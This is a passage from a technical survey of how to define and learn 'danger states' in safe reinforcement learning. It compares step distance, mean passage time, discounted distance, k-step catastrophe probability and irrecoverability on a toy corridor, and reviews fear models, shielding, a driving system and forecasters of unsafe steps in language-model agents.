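The method still worked well there. With a radius of 5, all the agents with a fear model stopped falling off within 14 runs. The classifier learned from actual falls, and no player ever fell from the middle of the hill in five steps. The result is therefore evidence for penalising states that catastrophes tend to follow, but not for defining danger by the number of possible transitions to a catastrophe.

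Ignoring unlikely transitions would fix this problem, but it can miss risks that accumulate over many steps. If the backward search counts an action only when it enters the current set with a probability of at least 1%, N gets an infinite distance and X, L and E keep theirs. But if the chance of catastrophe at N were 0.9% per step, N's distance would still be infinite, even though an agent that stayed there for 100 steps would have about a 60% chance of ending in C.

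## Danger as a short expected time to catastrophe

When transitions are random, Lipton and colleagues replace step distance with "the minimum mean passing time between the states". By this measure, N is no longer as close to catastrophe as X. They mention the change only in a one-line footnote without developing it, and their algorithm never computes the passing time.

### From the footnote to a definition

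The hitting time T of C is the number of steps until the agent first enters C. It depends on the policy and on luck, and it is infinite in any run that never reaches C. The mean passage time m(s) is the smallest expected hitting time that any policy can achieve from s:

m(s) = min over policies of E[T], starting from s

A state s is dangerous at radius k if m(s) < k. The minimum is the expected time for an agent that heads for catastrophe as fast as it can. Without the minimum, the expected time would depend on the agent's policy as well as the state. For example, if an agent always stays at H, the expected time from H is infinite, but that doesn't make H safe if the agent may later forget to stay there.

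The footnote's definition uses the time between two single states, which causes a problem when there are several catastrophes. Suppose every action in some state leads to a collision or into a canal, each with probability 1/2. Catastrophe is certain on the next step, yet the expected time to either one is infinite, because the agent may end up in the other. We therefore measure the time to the whole set C. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) defines hitting times for target sets in the same way.

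### Computing it one step at a time

An agent outside C must take at least one step. After that step it is in some new state s′, from which the shortest expected time is m(s′). This gives a recursion:

m(s) = 1 + minₐ Σ p(s′ | s, a) m(s′) if s is outside C, and m(s) = 0 if s is in C

*Adversarial Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning* (Durugkar, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) uses the same recursion with a goal in place of C. One of its test grids has a wind from the top, so upward moves succeed only 60% of the time. If a failed move leaves the agent where it was, moving up one cell takes 1/0.6 attempts on average, so a target three cells above is 5 expected steps away instead of 3.

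When transitions are deterministic, the recursion adds 1 to the smallest value among the possible next states. The backward search assigns step distances the same way, so m(s) = d(s). With random transitions, m(s) can be larger than d(s) but never smaller, because every run takes at least d(s) steps to reach C. Replacing step distance with mean passage time at the same radius can therefore remove states from the danger set but cannot add any.

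In the corridor, X has a mean passage time of 1, E has 2, R has 3 and H has 4, the same as their step distances. At N, the agent takes one step and then, with probability 0.999999, is back where it started:

m(N) = 1 + 0.999999 × m(N), so m(N) = 1,000,000

N is no longer a danger state at any sensible radius. The same correction helps with the unbounded noise in Adventure Seeker.

Rare transitions lengthen the mean even more when several must happen in a row. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* bounds the expected time when the agent can reach the target from every state within D steps, using transitions that each have probability at least p. In any block of D steps that begins before the agent has reached the target, it gets there with probability at least p^D, so the expected time is at most D/p^D. For N, the bound is exactly one million. If each of the four forward moves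 in the corridor succeeded only one time in ten and otherwise sent the agent back to H, the step distance from H would still be 4, but the mean passage time would be 11,110 and the bound would be 40,000.

### Why L looks perfectly safe

L leads to C with probability 1/2 and otherwise to the permanently safe state, whose mean passage time is infinite. Averaging over the two outcomes makes m(L) infinite too. Under this definition, L counts as safer than N and as safe as the permanently safe state, even though half of all visits to L end in catastrophe on the next step.

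Any chance of never reaching catastrophe, however small, makes the expected time to it infinite. *Relation between Hitting Times and Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains* (2026) gives an example in which the probability of reaching a target is n/(n + 1). This probability approaches 1 as n grows, but the expected time is infinite for every n. A definition based on expected time would thus count a state as perfectly safe even if the agent escaped catastrophe only once in a million visits.

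Minimising the expected time to a target is called the stochastic shortest path problem. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) points out that this problem is defined only if some policy reaches the target with probability one. The paper's counterexample is much like L. It has one decision state, a target and a sink from which the target is unreachable. The best action reaches the target with probability 3/4, which an expected time cannot express. However, the probability of reaching the target does not reflect how long the agent takes, since it is the same whether the agent arrives in one step or after a long chain of intermediate states.

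States like L are probably common. Many tasks have a goal that ends the episode, after which no catastrophe can occur. If the agent has some chance of reaching the goal whatever it does, its mean passage time to C is infinite.

The fault can also distort finite values. Suppose one action leads to C with probability 99% and otherwise to permanent safety, while another leads to C with certainty in 1,000 steps. The first action's mean time to C is infinite, so the minimum comes from the second, and the state is rated 1,000 steps from catastrophe.

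An infinite expected time to reach a goal is a useful warning that the agent may never get there, but an infinite expected time to catastrophe makes a state look safe.

Averaging only over the runs that end in catastrophe would give L a value of 1. But it would also give 1 to a state that has a one-in-a-million chance of immediate catastrophe and is otherwise permanently safe, which is the mistake the mean was supposed to correct.

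*Hitting time for Markov decision process* (Jiang, Tavakoli and Zhao, 2022) obtains finite times by having the process restart with probability 1 − γ at each step. If γ is 0.99 and every restart puts the agent back at L, the expected time from L is about 102 steps. If restarts put the agent at X instead, the expected time from L is about 51 steps. The expected time therefore depends on where episodes begin, which should not affect how dangerous L is.

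### Discounting the time

Research on temporal distances, which measure how long it takes to get from one state to another, offers a better repair. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, propose what they call the successor distance. For a terminal catastrophe, it is

D(s) = min over policies of −log E[γ^T]

γ^T is 1 if the agent is already in C, shrinks as the hitting time grows, and is 0 if the agent never reaches C. Runs that never reach C therefore add nothing to E[γ^T], whereas any positive probability of such runs makes the mean passage time infinite. If each run had a probability of 1 − γ of being stopped at every step, E[γ^T] would be the probability of reaching C before being stopped.

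Myers and colleagues start instead from the probability of finding the agent in the target state at a random future time. They compare this probability for an agent that starts at the target and one that starts at s, and prove that the ratio depends only on E[γ^T]. This makes the distance practical to learn, because a network can estimate the probabilities from pairs of states in recorded runs.

To convert D(s) into steps, divide it by −log γ. A catastrophe that is certain to come after exactly n steps then has a distance of n, whatever the discount factor. The corridor values are:

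| State | Mean passage time | Discounted distance, γ = 0.99 | Discounted distance, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| R | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| H | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| L | Infinite | About 70 | 2 |
| N | 1,000,000 | About 917 | About 20 |

At L, T is 1 with probability 1/2 and infinite otherwise, so E[γ^T] is γ/2. With γ = 0.99 this is 0.495, and the distance is log 0.495 / log 0.99, or about 70. With γ = 0.5 it is 0.25, which is 0.5², so the distance is exactly 2.

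L is now closer to catastrophe than N, as it should be. But at a radius of 3, L is a danger state if γ is 0.5 and not if γ is 0.99. The discount factor γ determines how much delay is equivalent to a given drop in the probability of catastrophe. Halving that probability adds one step to the distance when γ is 0.5, but 69 steps when γ is 0.99. With the same radius and γ at 0.99, a state like L would count as dangerous only if its chance of immediate catastrophe were above 98%.

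The designer can use a different discount factor from the task's. If a state leads to C with probability q on the next step and is otherwise permanently safe, it falls inside radius k when q is greater than γ^(k−1). For a radius of 3 to cover every such state with q above 10%, the designer would set γ to about 0.32. The danger set then depends on both the radius and the discount factor, so the designer has to decide how much risk matters as well as how many steps.

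The two earlier definitions are the limits of this one. As γ approaches 0, the discounted distance approaches the step distance, because the shortest possible run outweighs all the others. As γ approaches 1, it approaches the mean passage time. For any γ between 0 and 1, it never exceeds the mean, since Durugkar and colleagues prove that E[γ^T] is at least γ raised to the expected time. The discounted distance equals the mean only if the hitting time does not vary. At N the hitting time varies enormously, so the discounted distance is 917 steps while the mean is 1,000,000.

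A short discounted distance also guarantees some probability of reaching the target soon. *SUN* (2026) proves that the probability of arriving within n steps is at least E[γ^T] − γ^(n+1). For L with γ = 0.5, this guarantees at least a 12.5% chance of arriving within two steps, well below the true chance of 50%.

### Quasimetrics and the triangle inequality

Ordinary distance is a metric, and one requirement of a metric is that the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A. A quasimetric drops this requirement. It keeps the rules that distances are never negative, that a state is at distance 0 from itself, and that a detour is never a shortcut:

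d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z)

The last rule is the triangle inequality. Step distance is a quasimetric rather than a metric, because an agent in an MDP can sometimes get from one state to another but not back.

The discounted distance obeys the triangle inequality even when transitions are random. An agent can go from x to z through y, so its probability of reaching z before the cut is at least the product of the probabilities for the two legs. Taking the negative logarithm turns this product into a sum.

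The triangle inequality could be useful for identifying danger states because catastrophes are rare in the data. Suppose an agent has often gone from H to E and turned back, and has once gone from E to C. No recorded run goes from H to C. But H is 2 steps from E and E is 2 steps from C, so H can be at most 4 steps from C. A network whose structure enforces the inequality makes this inference automatically. Researchers call this "stitching". A fear model trained on labelled runs has no such rule and would learn only from the run that ended in C.

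### Learning the distances in random environments

Much of the research on learning quasimetrics avoids the problem of random transitions. *Transitive RL* (2025) assumes deterministic dynamics and notes that many earlier studies did too. *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (Yamada, Pence and Singh, 2026) makes the same assumption. It builds on Quasimetric RL, an earlier method that makes all distances as large as possible while keeping the distance across every observed transition at 1 or less. In a deterministic environment with enough data, this recovers the shortest paths. In a random environment, the method treats a single chance transition as a move that the agent could choose, so one recorded accident at N would put N within one step of C again.

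Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, tackle random transitions directly. Their method first learns the discounted distance for whatever policy collected the data, and then tightens it towards the distance for the best policy. Besides the triangle inequality, it requires the distance after taking action a in state s to satisfy

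d(s, a) = −log γ − log E[e^(−d(s′))]

Like the recursion for the mean, this one adds a fixed amount for the step just taken. But it averages e^(−d) over the next states instead of d, so an infinite distance contributes 0 to the average. The procedure provably converges to the optimal distance if the data cover every state and action, even if the policy that collected the data was poor.

The experiments include mazes with random teleports. In one, where a simulated ant had to reach goals, the new method succeeded 49.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% for Quasimetric RL and 32.0% for GCIVL, which learns values without a quasimetric. In another, where the agent was a moving point, the new method succeeded 29.3% of the time, Quasimetric RL 8.6% and GCIVL 44.4%. Handling randomness properly clearly helps a quasimetric method, but GCIVL's lead in the second maze shows that a quasimetric is not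 always the best choice.

Zheng, Myers and colleagues (*Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) updated learned distances over many steps at once. Their method worked on simulated tasks of up to 4,000 steps and on a real robot that manipulates objects. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (*Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance*, 2025) used the successor distance to reward agents for reaching states far from those they had already visited. They also compared the successor distance with a classifier that predicts whether two states are within a set number of steps, which is close to what a fear model does. In a spiral maze, the classifier recognised nearby states but could not tell most of the others apart, while the learned distance closely matched the true one.

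### Goals and catastrophes

Researchers built these methods for reaching goals or exploring, not for avoiding catastrophes. Myers and colleagues wanted their 2024 method to be "maximally conservative in determining which goals we can reach", which means assuming that a goal is far away when data are scarce. If the target is C, the same assumption makes unfamiliar states look far from catastrophe. A designer who reused such a method for danger states would want it to assume a short distance instead.

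A distance to a goal can reveal some failures. A fallen robot may lie right next to its goal and never reach it. In *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026), a learned quasimetric assigns a short time to falling and a long time to recovering, even though no one labels falls as failures. The planner averages the time to the goal over several possible futures, so a plan that risks a fall scores badly. This method penalises anything that delays reaching the goal, including harmless obstacles, but misses catastrophes that cause no delay.

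Explicit information about failure seems to help. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) gave a goal-reaching learner one extra bit that recorded whether the agent had failed. The agents survived longer on average in all 12 tasks and spent more time at their goals. The gains were largest for simulated humanoids, which fail easily.

Mani and colleagues designed their representation for avoidance from the start. Instead of reducing the hitting time to one number, it gives a separate probability for each number of steps to catastrophe, up to a fixed horizon, and the probability of staying safe until then. For L, the correct output is 1/2 at one step and 1/2 for staying safe, which requires no discount factor.

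## Danger as the probability of catastrophe within k steps

Mani and colleagues' representation gives a separate probability for each number of steps to catastrophe. Adding up the first k of these gives the probability of reaching C within k steps, called the k-step catastrophe probability. Lipton and colleagues had described danger in much this way in 2016, and pointed out that this probability, unlike step distance, depends on the policy.

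### The definition and its recursion

For an agent that starts at s and follows a policy π, the k-step catastrophe probability is

Pₖ(s) = P(T ≤ k)

where T is the hitting time of C. A state is dangerous if Pₖ(s) is above some tolerance Δ. The designer therefore has to choose two numbers, a horizon and a tolerance, where step distance needed only a radius.

The calculation works backwards from a horizon of zero, at which P₀(s) is 1 in C and 0 everywhere else. Each round then allows one more step:

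Pₙ(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σ p(s′ | s, a) Pₙ₋₁(s′) if s is outside C, and Pₙ(s) = 1 if s is in C

The inner sum runs over the possible next states. Suppose an agent in the corridor chooses each of its two actions half the time. Starting at E, it can reach C within five steps either by going straight through X, with probability 1/2, or by going back to R, returning to E and then going through X, with probability 1/8. So P₅(E) is 0.625.

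This definition distinguishes between L and N, the two states that caused trouble earlier. The probability of catastrophe within five steps is 0.5 from L and about five in a million from N, so any sensible tolerance separates them. The probability from N exceeds that from L only at horizons beyond about 693,000 steps. The definition also corrects the classification, based on expected time, of the state 1,000 steps from catastrophe. If the agent takes the action with a 99% chance of leading to C, the probability of catastrophe within five steps of that state is 0.99.

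### Whose behaviour counts

The random agent is only one possible choice of policy. For the worst policy, the recursion takes the maximum over actions instead of the average, and for the best policy it takes the minimum. At a horizon of 5, the corridor gives:

| State | Worst policy | Best policy | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0.625 |
| R | 1 | 0 | 0.375 |
| H | 1 | 0 | 0.1875 |
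| L | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| N | About 0.000005 | About 0.000005 | About 0.000005 |

The probability of catastrophe within k steps depends entirely on the choice of policy when the agent starts at E, R or H, but the policy makes no difference at X, L or N, where the agent has no control.

Under the worst policy, the probability of catastrophe within k steps is positive wherever C is at most k steps away. Defining danger by step distance is therefore the special case that assumes the worst policy and sets the tolerance to zero. Raising the tolerance removes N from the danger set, but H, R and E still score 1, because a policy that heads for C from any of them is certain to reach it within k steps.

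Under the best policy, E has a score of 0, although one wrong move there is fatal. That score is reasonable if a reliable controller can take over whenever the agent goes wrong, but it is a poor guide for a learner that may soon forget which moves are safe.

If the score is based on the agent's current policy, it changes as the agent learns. Once the agent always turns back at E, E scores 0. If the agent later starts going forward one time in ten, the score rises to at least 0.1. Anyone who knew the policy and the transition probabilities could calculate the new score immediately. But a score learned only from the agent's recent experience would rise only after some of those forward moves had ended in C, and danger states were supposed to make such reminders unnecessary.

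### Risk without a horizon

Letting k grow without limit gives the risk function that Geibel and Wysotzki defined in 2005. The risk of a state under a policy is the probability that the agent ever enters an error state:

ρ(s) = P(some later state, or s itself, is an error state)

They showed that risk is a value function for a second signal. An agent that enters an error state moves on to an extra state η and receives a signal of 1 for that transition. The signal is 0 for every other transition. Without discounting, the signal sums to 1 over an episode that contains an error and to 0 otherwise, so its expected sum equals the probability of an error. A variant of Q-learning can then find the policy with the lowest risk.

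Geibel and Wysotzki usually looked for the policy with the highest value among those whose risk stayed below a threshold ω, rather than the policy with the lowest risk. A large penalty would also discourage errors, but the designer could not tell from the penalty how likely an error remained.

Without a horizon, risk doesn't measure how soon the catastrophe comes. A randomly moving agent in the corridor eventually reaches C, so H, R and E all have a risk of 1. N also has a risk of 1, which makes it look twice as dangerous as L. Risk works well in a task such as Geibel and Wysotzki's tank, which lasts 16 steps, because the length of the task serves as the horizon. In a very long task, almost any small, repeated chance of catastrophe adds up to near certainty.

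### Bounded safety with a tolerance

Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set both a horizon and a tolerance. A state satisfies Δ-bounded safety if, under a fixed policy,

P(every state from now until step n is safe) ≥ 1 − Δ

A state fails this test exactly when its n-step catastrophe probability is above Δ. With n = 5 and Δ = 0.1, state E fails for the random agent and passes for an agent that always turns back.

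Goodall and Belardinelli use the test in a shield, a program that checks the agent's actions before they take effect. The shield simulates what would happen if the agent carried on with its usual policy. If the test fails, a backup policy trained to avoid violations chooses the action instead. Bounded prescience shielding, an earlier method for Atari games, searched a simulator for any safe path ahead, which amounts to judging a state by the best policy rather than the agent's own. Goodall and Belardinelli's estimate is somewhat pessimistic because it assumes the agent will follow its usual policy for all n steps, although the shield could step in after one.

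Exact calculation is too slow for a game whose states are screen images, so they estimate the probability from m simulated runs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within ε of the truth if

m ≥ (1 / 2ε²) log(2/δ)

For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this requires 738 runs. If the runs come from a learned model instead of the real transition probabilities, the number rises to 2,952. The learned model's predicted distribution over next states must also be within ε/n of the true one in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. For a horizon of n = 15 steps, that limit is about 0.003.

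Sampling error also forces a choice between accepting some states that are too dangerous and rejecting some that are safe enough. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, accepts a state only if the share of safe runs is at least 1 − Δ + ε, where Δ is the tolerated probability of catastrophe and ε is the sampling error. With Δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, at least 95% of the runs must be safe, so a state with a 7% chance of catastrophe will usually fail even though it is within the tolerance. The sampling error must also be no larger than the tolerance, or the required share would exceed 100% and no state could pass.

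A bounded horizon can miss a catastrophe that lies just beyond it. In Goodall and Belardinelli's illustration, a robot that looks two squares ahead can avoid one vat of acid but steps onto a conveyor belt that carries it into another. Simulating many more steps would let the model's errors build up, so they added "safety critics", networks that estimate the violations after the simulation ends.

### How the fear model learns

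Lipton and colleagues' fear model, F, learns from the agent's past experience and needs no simulator. It is a neural network like the DQN, but it outputs a single score between 0 and 1.

When the detector registers a catastrophe, the algorithm puts the last k states of the episode into a danger buffer and the earlier states into a safe buffer. (The pseudocode puts one more state in the danger buffer than the text describes.) If the episode was shorter than k turns, all its states go into the danger buffer. After every turn, the fear model trains on a small batch of states, half from the danger buffer, labeled 1, and half from the safe buffer, labeled 0.

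The DQN also trains after every turn, but its target now includes a penalty:

y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

The penalty weight λ sets the size of the penalty. An untrained fear model gives meaningless scores, so the algorithm phases the penalty in. At step t the weight is

λₜ = min(λ, λt/k_λ)

where k_λ is the length of the phase-in. On Adventure Seeker, λ was 40 and k_λ was 1,000, so the weight was 10 at step 250 and reached full strength at step 1,000.

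In the corridor, the target for a move from R to E includes −λF(E), so the agent learns to turn back at R when F(E) is high.

This works only if the fear model retains what the DQN has forgotten. Balanced sampling helps because half of every batch for the fear model comes from the danger buffer, even if catastrophes have become so rare that the DQN hardly ever trains on one.

In Geibel and Wysotzki's definition of risk, an error counts once, if it happens, whereas the fear penalty applies on every step into a state with a positive score. An agent that spends ten steps in a danger zone and leaves unharmed may accumulate a penalty of up to 10λ before discounting. The penalty therefore discourages staying near C as well as entering it.

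Lipton and colleagues also tested the method on three Atari games, with k = 5 and λ = 0.5. Agents with a fear model scored higher than plain DQNs on all three. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, a randomly exploring DQN never scored within the few thousand episodes allowed, while the agent with a fear model learned quickly. In Seaquest, however, the agent with a fear model lost lives about as often as the plain DQN. Lipton and colleagues suggest that it may have been trading lives for points. The higher scores are therefore good evidence that the penalty can speed up learning, but weaker evidence that it prevents catastrophes.

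### What the labels show

A danger label is more reliable evidence of distance than a safe label. If the agent visits a state j steps before a catastrophe, a route of j steps exists, so the state's step distance is at most j. A danger label is therefore always correct about distance, except for the extra state in the pseudocode. A safe label shows only that no catastrophe followed within k steps on that occasion. With k = 5, N would receive about 200,000 safe labels for each danger label, although C is only one step away.

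With enough data, the proportion of danger labels at a state therefore reflects the probability of catastrophe within k steps, not the step distance. This probability is not specific to any one policy, because Lipton and colleagues collect the labels throughout training, and the labels therefore reflect the behaviour of many policies.

Suppose the agent visits E 1,000 times while moving randomly. With k = 5, about 625 of those visits get danger labels. It then learns to turn back and visits E another 9,000 times without an accident. The proportion of danger labels falls to about 6%, while the probability of catastrophe within 5 steps under the current policy is 0. The old labels no longer describe the agent's behavior, but they are still useful because they keep some penalty on E in case the agent starts to drift. Their effect weakens as more safe visits accumulate.

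The fear model's score is not this proportion either, because balanced sampling inflates it. If danger states make up a share b of the data, a perfectly trained classifier's score F corresponds to a probability of

p = bF / (bF + (1 − b)(1 − F))

Suppose danger states are 1% of the data. A score of 0.5 then means a probability of 1%, a score of 0.9 means about 8%, and a score of 0.99 means 50%. The scores rank states in the same order as the probabilities, but they distort the sizes of the penalties. A state with a 1% chance of catastrophe gets half the penalty of a state where catastrophe is certain.

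Lipton and colleagues call the score a probability, but a designer willing to tolerate a 10% probability of catastrophe would have to set the cut-off at about 0.92. The right cut-off also changes during training. If catastrophes become rarer and b falls to 0.1%, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.1%.

### How much a wrong score can cost

Lipton and colleagues' Theorem 1 assumes a perfect fear model. Theorem 2 allows for errors by limiting how much return the agent can lose when it learns from an estimated fear model F̂ instead of the true one, F. The loss depends on the average error |F − F̂| over the states that the agent visits, multiplied by the penalty weight. With probability at least 1 − δ, that average error is at most

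3200 (VC + log(1/δ)) / N

N is the number of training examples. VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the classifier, roughly the largest number of examples it could fit no matter how they are labeled. A more flexible classifier needs more data.

The constant makes the guarantee hard to use. For a classifier with a VC dimension of 1,000, getting the average error below 0.1 with 95% confidence would take about 32 million examples, and neural networks usually have much higher dimensions. A bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/N also normally requires some classifier in the class to get every label right. No classifier can do that here, because the same state can be labeled dangerous on one visit and safe on another.

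The bound also depends on γ_plan, the discount factor used for planning, which can be lower than the task's own. A lower γ_plan stops errors from spreading over many future steps but makes the agent more short-sighted. Lipton and colleagues recommend keeping the task's discount factor when there is enough data to make the product of λ and the error small.

An appendix deals with a more serious difficulty. The fear model trains on states visited by the old policy, but its errors matter in the states that the new policy visits. If ω(s) and ω′(s) describe how often the old and new policies visit each state, the bound gains a further term:

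(λ / (1 − γ_plan)) ∫ |ω′(s) − ω(s)| ds

With λ = 0.5 and γ_plan = 0.99, the factor in front of the integral is 50, so the term is small only if the two policies visit almost the same states. Lipton and colleagues expect successive policies to become more alike as the fear model stabilizes. But the method is meant for learners whose policies swing back and forth. Each swing makes this term large, so the theorem's guarantee is weakest for these learners.

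### A graded fear signal for driving

A recent driving system calculates fear from a model of the road ahead instead of labelling past states. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, trained several neural networks to predict the next state and the probability of a safety violation. Their fear signal is

fear = βĉ + (1 − β)σ̂

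where ĉ is the predicted probability of a violation, σ̂ measures the networks' uncertainty, and β sets the balance between them. They also simulate a few steps ahead to detect danger that has not yet reached the car.

Including uncertainty makes unfamiliar situations count as dangerous, whereas Lipton and colleagues' fear model may give a low score to a state unlike anything in its buffers. But the signal is then no longer a probability. With β = 0.5, for example, a predicted risk of 10% with an uncertainty of 0.9 gives the same fear as a predicted risk of 90% with an uncertainty of 0.1.

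During training, fear reduces the value of actions, with a penalty weight that rises automatically when average fear is above a target. When fear passes a threshold, an expert driver takes over. In most of the simulated tests, this driver was another trained policy. The threshold drops when the model has been predicting badly. After the researchers switched the car to a new route, fear and takeovers rose at once, and takeovers then declined as the car adapted.

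They also tested the system on 100 traffic scenes it had not trained on, taken from recordings by the driverless car company Waymo. In one version, the other vehicles behaved more dangerously than in the recordings.

| Method | Collision rate, recorded traffic | Collision rate, dangerous traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning (SAC) | 21.2% | 43.8% |
| Earlier method with a predicted safety signal (FNI-RL) | 12.4% | 29.0% |
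| Hu and colleagues | 8.8% | 13.2% |

The improvement is large, but it cannot all be attributed to the fear signal, because the new system also learned from the expert's takeovers. Hu and colleagues warn that the signal may be badly calibrated when sensors fail or a situation is very unusual, and a car would most need a reliable signal in those situations.

### Forecasting failures in language models

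Several research groups have begun to forecast unsafe behaviour in language models, where a step is a turn in a conversation or an action with a software tool. *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the k-step probability. Its system, RECAST, reads the conversation so far and estimates, for each of the next H turns, the probability that the first unsafe response will come on that turn. The sum of these estimates is the probability of an unsafe response within H turns. This probability depends on how both the user and the model behave, since a malicious user can spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages.

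RECAST predicted 88.3% of failures, on average 2.41 turns in advance, with a false alarm rate of 12.3%. Half of the 10,000 conversations in its dataset were harmful, which creates the same problem as balanced sampling. If one real conversation in 1,000 were heading for a failure, and the error rates stayed the same, only about one alarm in 140 would be correct. The real proportion would probably be higher, because many of the harmless conversations in the dataset were designed to be hard to tell from harmful ones.

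*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated household robot controlled by the language model GPT-4o-mini. It describes each situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It estimates the transition probabilities between these situations from 30 recorded runs of each task, then uses them to estimate the probability that the robot will stay safe. If this probability falls below a threshold, a monitor either stops the robot or adds a warning to its prompt.

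| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stops the robot below 90% | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warns the robot below 90% | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping the robot prevented most accidents largely because it also kept the robot from doing most of its work, so the warnings look like the better compromise. The monitor calculates the probability of staying safe forever, which has no time limit, like Geibel and Wysotzki's risk. Wang and colleagues mention a finite-horizon version, but these results do not use it. Thirty runs are also far fewer than the 185 or more needed to guarantee an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence.

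A third system labels the steps before a failure much as the fear model does, but with gradually weaker labels further back. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, train their monitor for tool-using agents on a target of

exp(−(j − 1)/ρ)

for a step that comes j steps before the first hazardous action, up to a maximum of K steps. If ρ is 2, the target is 1 for the step just before the hazard and about 0.37 for a step three before it. Like the fear score, this number measures closeness on recorded runs and is not itself a probability. The monitor intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe long runs.

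Forecasts become less reliable further ahead. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models as forecasters on recorded runs, up to six actions ahead. Models that forecast the next action well often did worse on later ones. Because most actions were harmless, a model could also have fairly high overall accuracy while missing many of the risky ones.

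These tests were about whether one particular future action would be unsafe, not whether anything would go wrong before then. At L, the chance of entering C is 0.5 on the first step and 0 on the second, but the chance of entering it within two steps is 0.5. A forecaster could therefore be wrong about when a failure will happen and still be right that it will happen within k steps. Zhao and colleagues' results are a reason to be cautious about long horizons, but they do not directly measure the error in a k-step catastrophe probability.

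## Danger as having no safe course left

On a two-way road, a driver can be a second from a head-on crash for the whole journey and still arrive safely, because the driver can always stay in lane. On this view, a state is dangerous only when the agent can no longer avoid catastrophe, however near the catastrophe is. Danger therefore depends on the best the agent could do from that state, not on its current policy or the shortest route to C.

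### Too late to brake

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) calls a state irrecoverable if it is not itself a catastrophe but every sequence of actions from it leads to one. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (Luo and Ma, 2022) calls a state viable if some policy starting there avoids catastrophe forever. When transitions are deterministic, every state outside the catastrophe set C is either irrecoverable or viable. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses "unrecoverable" and "dead end" for irrecoverable states.

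Thomas and colleagues illustrate the idea with a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but is too close and moving too fast to stop in time. Suppose that at each step the car can change its speed by at most 1 metre per step, up to a maximum of 5, and then moves at its new speed. If it brakes from a speed of 5, it covers 4, 3, 2 and 1 metres before it stops, or 10 in all. A collision is therefore certain if the pedestrian is 10 metres ahead, but the car can still stop in time if the distance is 11 metres.

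A stationary car 1 metre from the pedestrian is viable, since the driver can leave it there. Its step distance from catastrophe is 1, because it could pull forward. The speeding car 10 metres away has a step distance of 2, so step distance ranks the stationary car as more dangerous.

### The "every action" search

Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, add a time limit. A state is k-irrecoverable if the agent is certain to enter C within k steps whatever it does. A designer who knows the transitions can find these states with a backward search that starts from I₀ = C:

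Iₙ₊₁ = Iₙ ∪ { s : for every action a, Σ p(s′ | s, a) = 1 }

The sum runs over the states s′ in Iₙ. This search adds a state only if every action is certain to lead into the current set, whereas the search for step distances added a state if some action could lead there. A state added by round k is k-irrecoverable.

In the corridor, the search adds X in the first round because both of X's actions lead to C. It doesn't add E, because the agent can go back to R, and the search stops there. The "some action" search added every state on the line.

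Every k-irrecoverable state is within k steps of C. Whatever actions the agent takes from such a state, it enters C within k steps, so a route of at most k transitions exists. The converse fails at E, which is two steps from C, because the agent can stay safe forever from there. For an irrecoverable state, the step distance measures how soon the catastrophe could come, while the smallest k measures how long the agent could delay it.

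When transitions are random, a state can be irrecoverable when there is no time limit but not k-irrecoverable for any k. N is one example, because an agent there is certain to enter C eventually, after a million steps on average, but always has some chance of surviving the next k steps. At L, half the runs end in permanent safety, so catastrophe is never certain.

A stricter definition of safety would exclude both. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start with all states outside C and repeatedly remove any state where no action is certain to keep the agent in the remaining set. They prove that, under mild conditions, the remaining set shrinks to the viability kernel, the set of states from which the agent can avoid C forever with probability 1. In the corridor, this procedure removes X, L and N. But it would also remove every position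 on the hill in Adventure Seeker, because unbounded noise there always leaves some chance of a fall.

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* offers a compromise. A state is viable if some policy stays safe for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. With T = 100 and δ = 1%, this gives the result one would want for L and N:

| State | Certain to enter C within some fixed time | Certain to enter C eventually | Best policy has over 1% risk within 100 steps |
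|---|---|---|---|
| X | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| L | No | No | Yes |
| N | No | Yes | No |
| E, R and H | No | No | No |

The result for N depends on the horizon, since N's risk of catastrophe passes 1% after about 10,050 steps. This test uses the k-step catastrophe probability under the best policy, so the designer again has to choose a horizon and a tolerance.

### How large the penalty has to be

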